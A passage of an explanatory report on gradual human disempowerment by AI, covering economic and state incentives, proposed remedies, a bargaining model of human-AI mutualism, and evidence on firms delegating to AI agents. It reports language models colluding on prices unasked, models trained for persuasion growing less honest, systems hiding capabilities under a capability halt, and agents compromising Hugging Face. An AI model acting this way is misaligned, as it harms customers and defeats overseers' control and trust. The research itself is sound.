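The first is competition, which pushed the two wholesalers to delegate. AI is also easier to scale up than human expertise, because an expert takes years to train and a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Investors will therefore favour businesses that can grow this way.

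The law also encourages firms to automate, because employers of people have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI labour comes with few equivalent costs. Finally, if firms and students expect AI to take over a job, they stop investing in the skills that job requires. Fewer skilled people are then available, which gives firms another reason to automate.

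Many economists would reply that people can always find some work at some wage, because even a much more capable partner gains by specialising and trading with them. Duvenaud accepted the principle but thought the cost of dealing with people could exceed the value of their work. He said employers wouldn't want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and patients might one day think it similarly irresponsible to choose a human surgeon. His prediction concerns AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, so we can infer little from it about companies that use weaker systems.

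People's influence could begin to decline well before then. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Those teams could win by producing cheaper work, even if it reflects human values less faithfully, and employment figures might stay high throughout.

### Richer but less in charge

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy or become wealthier, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the part that people direct falls from nearly all of it to 5%. People would have about five times as much as before, but they would have no say over the other 95% of the economy.

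In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop maintaining infrastructure that only people use. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

Duvenaud, like Critch, expects a long comfortable period before the danger, which comes once the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short. By then people may have little power left to object.

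The authors consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if living standards never fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They become permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By this test, a rich public that could still vote to take decisions back is not yet permanently disempowered.

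It is also unclear how much control people have to lose. In a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), a summary of a follow-up project, David Manheim wrote that disempowerment implies losing control that people have now, but that writers on the subject define that control poorly. Duvenaud thinks people's deliberate control over their governments is already weak. If he is right, people have less control to lose than they think, but they have also depended more than they think on being useful.

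### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and carry out the law. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. This dependence gives people some power over the state. A government that taxes wages benefits when its people are educated and productive. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use discretion when a rule would be cruel.

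AI could weaken all of these holds. If most tax revenue came from the profits of AI companies, a government would lose little money by neglecting schools or ignoring voters. It could also keep order with machines that always obey. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can act more independently of their citizens because they can use this income to keep elites and the army loyal.

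Duvenaud named Saudi Arabia as the closest parallel. He said Norway handled its oil wealth well because it already had a strong democratic government that could commit to sharing the money. Norway is evidence that governments don't always neglect people whose taxes they don't need. But both countries still need people for almost everything else, so we can't infer from either what a government would do if it needed nobody.

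"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a failing institution could influence the institutions that might be expected to hold it in check. For instance, governments regulate companies, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying, campaign donations and advertising. If they win looser rules, they earn more and can spend more on further influence. Tobacco companies influenced policy and public attitudes this way for decades. Governments did eventually restrict smoking, which suggests that an industry can delay rules for a long time without preventing them forever.

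Culture could shift in the same direction. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested so strongly that the company could not ignore them. Duvenaud took this as an early sign that people will campaign for AI systems to receive resources, though he conceded that it was not disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted.

### If the great powers stopped competing

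Kulveit and colleagues list rivalry between states as only one of three reasons for governments to adopt AI, because countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind. The other two are efficiency and control. AI systems can process cases around the clock, and they don't take bribes, build factions or object on grounds of conscience. Both reasons would appeal to a government with no foreign rival. Companies would face the same four pressures, since none of them requires hostility between states.

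Rivalry matters more in Duvenaud's version. He expects people without jobs to have so much time to protest that governments will find it intolerable, and he thinks competition will force whichever party holds office to disempower the population. Wiblin doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force a prime minister to do this. Duvenaud replied that leaders might see the danger and coordinate early enough to avoid it. An agreement between the great powers could therefore remove one motive for repression, but a government that feared unrest at home would still have a reason to repress its people.

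Rivalry may not even harm citizens. MacInnes and colleagues, whom the paper cites, argue that competition forces states to adopt whatever works, whether or not it is good for people. Duvenaud mentioned a reply, a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers still settle on spending a lot on welfare. Rivalry has also helped ordinary people in the past. On one account, Prussia began to educate its citizens in the 1700s because it needed them for musket armies. Duvenaud also imagined a future Ireland attracting users with AI that they could instruct freely, much as Ireland now attracts companies with low taxes.

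The great powers might also make an agreement that harms everyone else. Wiblin suggested that if the United States and China stayed roughly equal, they would be tempted to divide the world's resources between them and disempower other countries.

Most of the argument would therefore still hold if rivalry ended, but it might not hold if AI itself were limited strictly enough. The full argument assumes that AI outcompetes people in almost every role, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An agreement against racing that interrupted this progress early could keep human work valuable and preserve the influence people get from it. But Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose this influence through many small advances rather than a single dramatic one. An agreement would not prevent this if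 it banned only the most powerful systems and let ordinary ones keep improving until they could replace most workers.

### Proposed remedies

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes. It suggests starting with better measurement. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. In government, the complexity of new laws could indicate whether people can still understand them.

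Some of the authors are also working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would turn the argument into specific questions for forecasters. Duvenaud admitted that good measures are hard to find. People who use AI to make better decisions may gain power at first and lose it later, and the numbers could look the same in both periods.

The paper's most direct remedies are deployment rules and taxes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenues progressively to support people and subsidise human work. These measures would reduce AI's economic benefits, so companies would have an incentive to evade them.

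Countries face a similar temptation. If only some of them give up AI's benefits to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the states where people have the least influence, according to the paper. The success of these measures "will depend on international coordination", and even then they will probably be stopgaps. Better relations between the United States and China could make such coordination easier, but a racing agreement alone would not provide it.

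"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes strengthening people's influence directly, through faster democratic processes, AI delegates that represent individuals, and better forecasting. Duvenaud and others are training language models only on text from before a certain year, such as 1930, and asking them to predict what happened next. If a forecasting method predicts past events well, leaders might have more reason to trust its warnings. The paper also calls for longer-term research into how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. A treaty could fund this research but could not yet write its results into rules.

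### Owning the machines

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would own the AI and collect its profits. He calls the gradual disempowerment paper's economic argument unconvincing as stated. People would stop earning wages, he argues, but some would still own capital, and highly capable AI could invest it for them. He acknowledges that only a small fraction of people would have such an income by default. He finds one version of the danger distinct and perhaps plausible, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power.

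Duvenaud compared future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They had land and political connections, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Something similar could happen to ordinary savers. At the time of the interview, many of the biggest AI companies were private, so most people could not buy shares in them directly.

The comparison fits people who own the wrong assets better than people who own the AI companies, because landowners missed out on the wealth from factories they didn't own. Duvenaud also worries that a small group of people who neither produce anything nor understand the economy might not keep their property for long. AI systems might gain rights and own property themselves, or governments might raise taxes on land that machines could use more productively. He admitted that he had no conclusive explanation for why people would fail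 to keep even a small income forever.

An income would not by itself let people direct the economy. Many shareholders today receive dividends from companies they know little about. That arrangement is tolerable partly because governments, workers and customers also influence those companies, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the influence of all three to weaken.

Workshop Labs, a company that Duvenaud advises, wants to spread ownership of AI. It plans to train personal AI assistants on their users' own data, so that each person would control the system that replaced them and keep what it earned. Duvenaud thought this might help for a while, but feared it could also speed up the replacement of people. In the long run, he expected a more intelligent general system to outcompete the personal ones.

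### Taxes and votes

If too few people own AI, governments could tax it and share the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that someone will receive the returns from automation and that governments can redistribute them, especially to people who lose their jobs. People would still be able to vote and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state just as the state comes to need people less. Citizens have some leverage over their government while they pay most of the taxes, but that leverage reverses if they live on government payments instead. Duvenaud added that people could no longer improve their position through work, so they would have to campaign for larger payments, often at the expense of other groups.

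*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It accepts this worry and concludes that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. Acting early makes sense, but a later government that no longer needed its citizens could still repeal the tax or spend the revenue on something else.

Voters might protect themselves if they acted while they still had leverage. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to save jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation. He also expects protest to lose its power. In 2022, Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine requirement drove to the capital and blocked streets for weeks, but people who no longer drive trucks for a living cannot do that. Wiblin is less pessimistic, because people would begin with wealth, votes and a strong interest in defending their rights.

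The disagreement is partly about timing. Lasting protections would remove the public's need to stay useful, but the public would have to recognise the danger and secure them while it is still useful, during years when most people may be getting richer.

### Advice from faithful AI

Duvenaud said the biggest reason for hope was that AI systems that truly served people could warn them in time. Such systems could help people understand their government, vote in their own interest and recognise harmful trends. But he gave two reasons why this might not be enough.

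People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. Duvenaud's examples were world wars and companies' tendency to become more bureaucratic. Even with perfect advice, the two wholesalers would stay trapped unless they had an enforceable agreement.

AI might also help countries coordinate. Wiblin described a proposal for the United States and China to build an AI system that both could inspect, and to give it the power to enforce their agreement. Duvenaud supported work on such tools but cautioned that AI systems might find them easier to use than people would. He thinks people will lose influence as the world gets better at coordinating, and that much depends on whether they can shape that coordination while they still have influence.

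His other doubt is about whose orders the advisers would follow. Governments have good reasons to stop AI from helping people build bombs, but they could also stop it from helping people organise an effective protest. Officials might then have fully obedient systems while everyone else used restricted ones. The AI would still obey the people in charge of it, but most of the public would not be among them.

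### Duvenaud's estimate

Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he meant a world that has lost almost everything he values, whether or not everyone has died. Wiblin had asked him to split the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave a single figure, so it is not an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone.

He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose their connection to the state, and then a coup, an alignment failure or some other rapid takeover finishes the process. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors likewise wrote that the gradual process probably makes a takeover more likely. An agreement that prevented a sudden takeover could therefore reduce the total risk even if it did nothing about the gradual process.

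Duvenaud's estimate also depends heavily on his values. He said it would be only 5–10% if he thought a thriving civilisation of competing machines was a good outcome. The higher number reflects his belief that competition will eventually cause attempts at global coordination to fail. He called his intuitions on this very weak and said nobody should take his answer very seriously. Wiblin instead leaned towards expecting either one group to take over or the major powers to negotiate a settlement.

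Duvenaud said he was pessimistic partly because governments might take too much control over AI. An agreement to limit the AI race could increase that control if governments enforced it by restricting which models people can run themselves.

### A model of mutual need

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) examines the hope that people and AI will continue to depend on each other. Mutualism is a biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners. The paper uses a bargaining model to work out when people would remain at least as well off as they were before AI.

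In the model, people receive a share x of one unit of resources and an AI keeps the rest. The AI also makes people's resources s times as productive, so they need a share of only 1/s to be as well off as before. If people cooperate, the AI can produce κ from each unit of resources. Without their labour, institutions and infrastructure, it can produce only a fraction θ of that amount. The AI depends on people completely if θ is 0 and not at all if θ is 1.

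Suppose the AI does not care about people. Working alone with all the resources, it produces κθ. If it gives people a share x of the resources in return for their cooperation, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. This condition does not depend on κ, so greater capability does not change the AI's reason to share unless it also makes the AI more independent.

For example, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. An AI with θ at 0.8 would give up as much as 20%, so both sides can gain, provided that a share below 20% is enough to keep the human workforce and its infrastructure running. When θ reaches 0.95, the AI will give up at most 5%, and no deal it would accept leaves people as well off as before. Even at 0.8, an AI with enough bargaining power would give up only what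 it had to, which could leave people with less than they had before AI.

Competition among many AIs for people's cooperation does not solve the problem. The AIs would bid against each other until people received the full value of their contribution, but that value is only 1 − θ. It is 5% when θ is 0.95, whether two AIs are bidding or a thousand, and zero when AIs are fully independent (θ = 1).

Competition among people weakens their bargaining position with AI. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups will undercut one another until none gets more than it would without a deal. People keep their leverage only if they jointly control something that AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. The United States and China might therefore preserve more leverage by controlling chips together than by competing to supply them. But the two governments would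 hold that leverage, and in Mohseni's example the group in control stays well off long after everyone else has come to depend on the AI's goodwill.

The AI in this bargain has its own goals, so it is an imperfect model of obedient systems. Mohseni answers that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it. The question is then how much those controllers care about everyone else, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues ask about companies and states.

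An AI that cares about people may share with them even when it doesn't need them. In the model, the AI's concern for people has a weight α between 0 and 1, and its own goal has weight 1 − α. People get about 0.63 units of benefit from their pre-AI standard of living. For a fully independent AI to leave them that well off, α must exceed κ/(κ + 0.63s). If s is 10, this threshold is about 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact values depend on the units, but the threshold approaches 1 if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's.

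That last assumption could be wrong. If s grew as fast as κ, the required care would stop rising, and an AI with modest goals might leave people alone. But Mohseni doubts that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy indefinitely.

Caring AIs also have to survive competition from AIs that keep everything. If caring AIs give people 10% of their resources and systems that keep more grow faster, the uncaring ones will spread unless they expect penalties to take at least 10% of their resources. If the penalty is half their resources, deterring them requires at least a 20% chance of detection. One caring AI cannot make up for the rest, so somebody has to police every system with substantial resources. Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the AI population.

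The model assumes, but does not show, that AI will become less dependent on people. New kinds of human work might keep appearing, but Mohseni cites horses as a historical warning. Their numbers in the United States fell sharply once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

People in the model can also halt the move to more independent AI and keep their current terms, which is roughly what a strict racing agreement would attempt. Mohseni advises them to secure binding commitments while they can still do so, and warns against a halt that depends only on capability, because capable systems would then have a reason to hide what they can do. A limit on training would not be enough if robots kept taking over the supply chain for chips and power. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power AI needs still requires people.

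## Evidence that competition leads companies to delegate to AI

Critch, Duvenaud and Mohseni all expect companies to hand more and more decisions to AI. According to the economic argument, competition will leave companies little choice. Companies are giving AI more work, but it is harder to tell how much authority they are giving it. There is even less evidence that competition causes them to delegate, because most experiments test what AI systems do with authority they already have.

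### Using AI and letting it decide

Most measures of how businesses use AI count the tasks it does, not the decisions it makes without approval. These measures would rise if a lender had AI draft its letters, even if people still decided who got a loan.

The AI company Anthropic publishes one such measure, the Economic Index, which classifies samples of the requests people send to its model Claude. It counts a conversation as automated if Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API was automated, compared with about 50% on its chat website. An API, or application programming interface, lets a company's software send requests directly to the model, so there may be no person typing them.

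Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the automated share of API traffic had dropped sharply by February. A large share of the traffic now came from Claude Code, a programming agent that splits one job into many small requests, and the index labels each request as a separate task. The drop may therefore reflect a change in what the index was counting rather than businesses taking back control.

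Two business uses at least doubled their share of API traffic in the three months to February. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails. The other was automated trading and market monitoring. Speed matters in both, which fits the idea that competition leads companies to delegate to AI, but some of the trading systems only proposed investments or kept traders informed.

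In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) began reporting how much autonomy users give Claude. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates this autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translation scores low because the source text largely determines the answer. Claude has to choose among many designs when building a website, so that scores high. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. For example, when the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt.

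A gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used the same class of model, so people seem to delegate more partly because the product makes it easy. A racing agreement that banned stronger models would not stop developers from releasing products that encourage people to delegate more to existing models.

The autonomy scale measures only how much latitude Claude has within a task, so a high score does not mean that a company acts on the result without checking it. Experience with AI also doesn't always lead to more delegation. In February, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand Claude a task with a single instruction, and more likely to work through it with Claude. The two groups may simply be different kinds of people with different jobs, but we would not expect this pattern if trust in AI just grew with use.

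### Agents inside AI companies

AI developers have delegated more work to AI than most companies, and they publish the most detailed figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

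The 46% describes what agents can finish, not the share of research decisions that OpenAI leaves to them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In September, OpenAI said that people still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, agents rarely did high-level planning.

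People may keep these powers and still lose track of what they are approving. In June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were still working fewer hours than people, but by mid-August they were contributing 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that interactive agents at that company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

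Human approval also slows agents down. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person to respond. Any company therefore has a reason to let agents proceed without asking, even if it has no rivals. A company with rivals would lose more by waiting, but nobody has measured how much more.

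Giving up agents can set back a company that relies on them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the most capable coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents work on AI, but their answers support the claim that a company would find it hard to give up agents while its competitors kept them. However, OpenAI paused some of its training work after its agents compromised Hugging Face, so even a company facing fierce competition can sometimes stop.

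AI companies are a poor guide to how much the rest of the economy delegates to AI. AI companies' staff know the tools unusually well, and the companies have a commercial reason to show how much the tools can do. An agreement to limit the AI race would also bind AI companies directly, so they could delegate less while banks and retailers delegated as much as before.

### Companies that buy AI

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI and three American universities that compared use of OpenAI's agent platform, Codex, with use of its chatbot, both at OpenAI and at outside organisations. The study found a shift from chat towards delegated work, but it measured use in tokens, and an agent can use many tokens without making any important decisions.

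Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 57% of the organisations surveyed used agents for work with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that ran from end to end or across several teams or business functions. The Production Web would need something like this second kind of process, extended across companies. Both figures come from a company that sells agents, and an end-to-end process can still require a manager's approval.

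For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude and heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, the businesses included law practices, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking firm. Only two said that AI had fully eliminated a role and cost someone a job, while ten had hired more people because of AI. About two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they otherwise would have.

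A company can replace people this way without deciding to put AI in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence because institutions stop needing their work. If so, slower hiring matters even when no one is dismissed. But the economists chose the businesses for variety, so the proportions do not describe companies in general. Anthropic's customers are also concentrated in certain kinds of work. About 30% of respondents to its June survey had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

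### Reasons to delegate without a rival

Most people in those interviews said AI helped them produce more rather than spend less. About half of these gains came from doing existing work faster. The rest came from better products or new services. For example, one dental office has an AI agent answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. The office might well have done this even without competitors.

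In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The company's real costs are presumably lower, but saving money cannot be its only reason for using AI either, because it is plainly paying for speed and ability.

A company with no competitors would also want faster work, lower costs and better service. Competition makes a difference if it forces a company to delegate after its rivals do, when it would otherwise have kept a person in charge. A company can delegate for both reasons at once. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's worked example, a monopolist would still automate half as large a share of its tasks as each firm in a crowded market.

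Whether companies delegate because of competition or because they like the results matters for policy. The two wholesalers in the invented example would both welcome a rule against delegation, because each earns more when neither delegates. The dental office would resent such a rule, because it would lose a service its patients like. Governments would find it harder to keep a deployment rule that makes every company worse off, and harder still to persuade other countries to adopt it. However, companies that delegate because they like the results can stop if they no longer like them. The economic argument depends on there being many companies that can't stop because they must delegate to survive.

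To find out how many companies delegate to AI because of competition, researchers would have to compare similar companies that face different numbers of competitors, or see whether companies delegate soon after a rival does. Pricing is a good place to look because companies have long used software to set prices, which anyone can see.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not announce when they started using it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in a station's pricing, such as more frequent price changes or quicker responses to rivals.

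Stations that were already doing well might have been more likely to buy the software, so simply comparing stations with and without it could mislead. The researchers therefore used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt, because a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

After stations adopted the software, margins rose only at those with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations that used it, since software that was just better at judging what drivers would pay should have helped isolated stations too.

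The study is good evidence about how delegation affects competition, but the economic argument needs evidence that competition leads companies to delegate. The result for two-station markets counts slightly against that claim. Unlike Arden in the invented example, a German station that adopted alone did not increase its margin, so it had less to gain by adopting first. Margin is the profit on each litre, so the station could still have gained by selling more fuel, but the study gives no sign that stations had to adopt to survive.

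The software was also much narrower than the management systems in the Production Web. It could change the price of petrol but could not close the station or find a new supplier.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without the long training that older algorithms needed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two of them compete in a simulated market, each setting the price for one firm over 300 rounds. After every round, each model received both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and it could write notes for its next turn. The models could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting cooperation or revealing that the other seller was a computer.

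In the simplest version, each unit cost 1 to make, and firm 1 sold

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Sales fall when a firm raises its own price and rise when its rival does.

Under this formula, each firm can gain by undercutting the other, but both earn less if they compete on price. If both charge about 1.93, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns about 34. If one firm cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 41 and its rival earns only 20. If each keeps choosing its best reply to the other's price, they end up at about 1.47, where each earns 22. Economists call this the competitive price, and customers would prefer it because it is lower.

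Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using GPT-4, a model from 2023. Prices settled above the competitive level with both. One set reminded the model that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The other repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, and it led to substantially higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to joint profits close to the highest possible.

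The models' notes help to explain why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues tested whether these notes affected prices by restarting the simulations from an early round, with a model's plans replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more. The models also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, which gives both sides a reason to keep prices high.

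This experiment shows that systems with ordinary goals can produce a result that nobody requested. Neither firm asked its model to collude, and a regulator who read the instructions would find no sign of a conspiracy. The result appeared with GPT-4 and with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and also when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

AI systems may still find it harder to settle on a high price in real markets because, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out, companies use models of different abilities, write private instructions, update at different times and know different things. Collusion can also involve more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran competing firms and divided the products between them without communicating. It also cites 2026 work on online shopping, in which platforms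 and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI agents.

These outcomes fall short of losing control of an economy. The firms in Fish and colleagues' market earned more than they would have by competing, so their owners had little reason to object. Customers were worse off, but changing the instructions reduced their losses. Nothing in the experiment made the higher prices permanent or prevented a person from setting prices instead.

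It is also unclear whether competition would force a firm to delegate in a market like this. Fish and colleagues gave the models control of prices from the start, so they did not test whether firms would choose to delegate. If the results carry over to real markets, firms might delegate pricing to escape competition. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, and that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Both findings are consistent with firms delegating to escape competition, but also with simpler explanations, such as AI being better at pricing.

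Whatever companies' motives for letting AI set prices, an agreement made today to limit the AI race would do little to stop them, because a model from 2023 was already good enough. Governments would need competition law or a rule on how companies deploy AI. Such a rule would be hard to write, since a few harmless-looking words in a model's instructions can noticeably change the prices customers pay.

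### Models trained to win customers

Competition might also change how AI systems behave once companies depend on them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and then tested whether the models had become less honest.

The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for a political candidate and posting about the news. Each model wrote competing messages for each product, candidate or news story. A larger model played 20 people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. The researchers then trained the small models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning used the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. Text feedback also trained the models to predict what the audience had thought.

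The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new examples for each task. Another model checked every message for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False content measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
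| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| News posts, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and both rose in every comparison.

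The best-known numbers from the paper make the effect look larger than it was. The 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation was an increase from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the other raised sales by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

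El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That preference would give a company a reason to use the trained model. But the share of misleading pitches had risen by only about a third of a percentage point, so new falsehoods can explain very little of the six-point advantage. If the automated check was accurate, a company could have discarded the misleading pitches and kept almost all the extra sales. This supports Christiano's view that behaving well puts a competitor at little disadvantage, at least in selling electronics.

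The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of stronger competition, because El and Zou did not vary how strong it was. They compared trained models with untrained ones, and training can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to winning. When they used rejection fine-tuning to train Qwen to sell, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% although its win rate hardly moved. A better test would be to train another copy on equally persuasive messages that had passed a check for accuracy, and see which copy customers preferred.

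Companies are still likely to train or select AI based on how customers respond, and the experiment shows how this can introduce faults nobody asked for. The researchers could easily measure the faults because they had the original product descriptions. A company that lets agents negotiate contracts or choose suppliers may have no such record to check the agents' work against.

### Why companies keep people in charge

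The most obvious reason people stay involved is that AI still makes mistakes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI's agents needed a person to step in on more than half of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Respondents to Anthropic's June survey most often said that AI would never be able to do certain tasks because it lacks judgement and an understanding of the situation. Claude produced more in work that corresponds to better-paid jobs, but users were also more involved, with about 1.5 times as many turns per conversation as in the lowest-paid third.

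Staff can also resist. One company in the *Working with AI* interviews tried to double the output of its expert reviewers by automating approvals. The reviewers objected, and managers considered offering them gift cards to accept the change. Five companies said they had pushed out employees who refused to use AI tools.

Legal liability gives managers another reason to stay involved. Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department, warned in 2026 that a company cannot claim a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works, and that blaming the model would not be a defence. His warning shows what the law may demand, but not how companies have responded. Liability can also make companies more secretive. A law firm had earlier advised clients not to discuss their pricing algorithms in public, because regulators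 might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors.

Some pricing products let a company set a minimum and maximum price, and the software chooses prices within that range without a person approving each one. A maximum would have stopped the two Amazon booksellers' prices from rising long before they reached $23 million. It would not prevent the collusion in Fish and colleagues' experiment unless it was close to the competitive price, and a profitable company has little reason to set it that low.

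There is little evidence that customers would insist on dealing with people. The dental patients who called late at night had been getting voicemail, so an AI agent was an improvement. They might feel differently about an AI agent that decided on their treatment.

If a racing agreement strictly limited AI capability, AI's mistakes would give companies a reason to keep human approval for longer. Without a strict limit, that reason could weaken quickly, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter research tasks in seven months. Liability doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, so it could remain a reason to keep human approval after the mistakes stop, but only if governments keep enforcing it against companies whose foreign rivals face no such risk.

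## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

A government that makes companies keep people in charge may lose business to countries that don't, so it has a reason to want the same rule abroad. In 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits. They agreed that their governments would talk about its risks and warn each other of incidents, and Trump's Treasury Secretary said they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits how fast developers may build AI or how much companies may delegate to it.

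### From Beijing to Shenzhen

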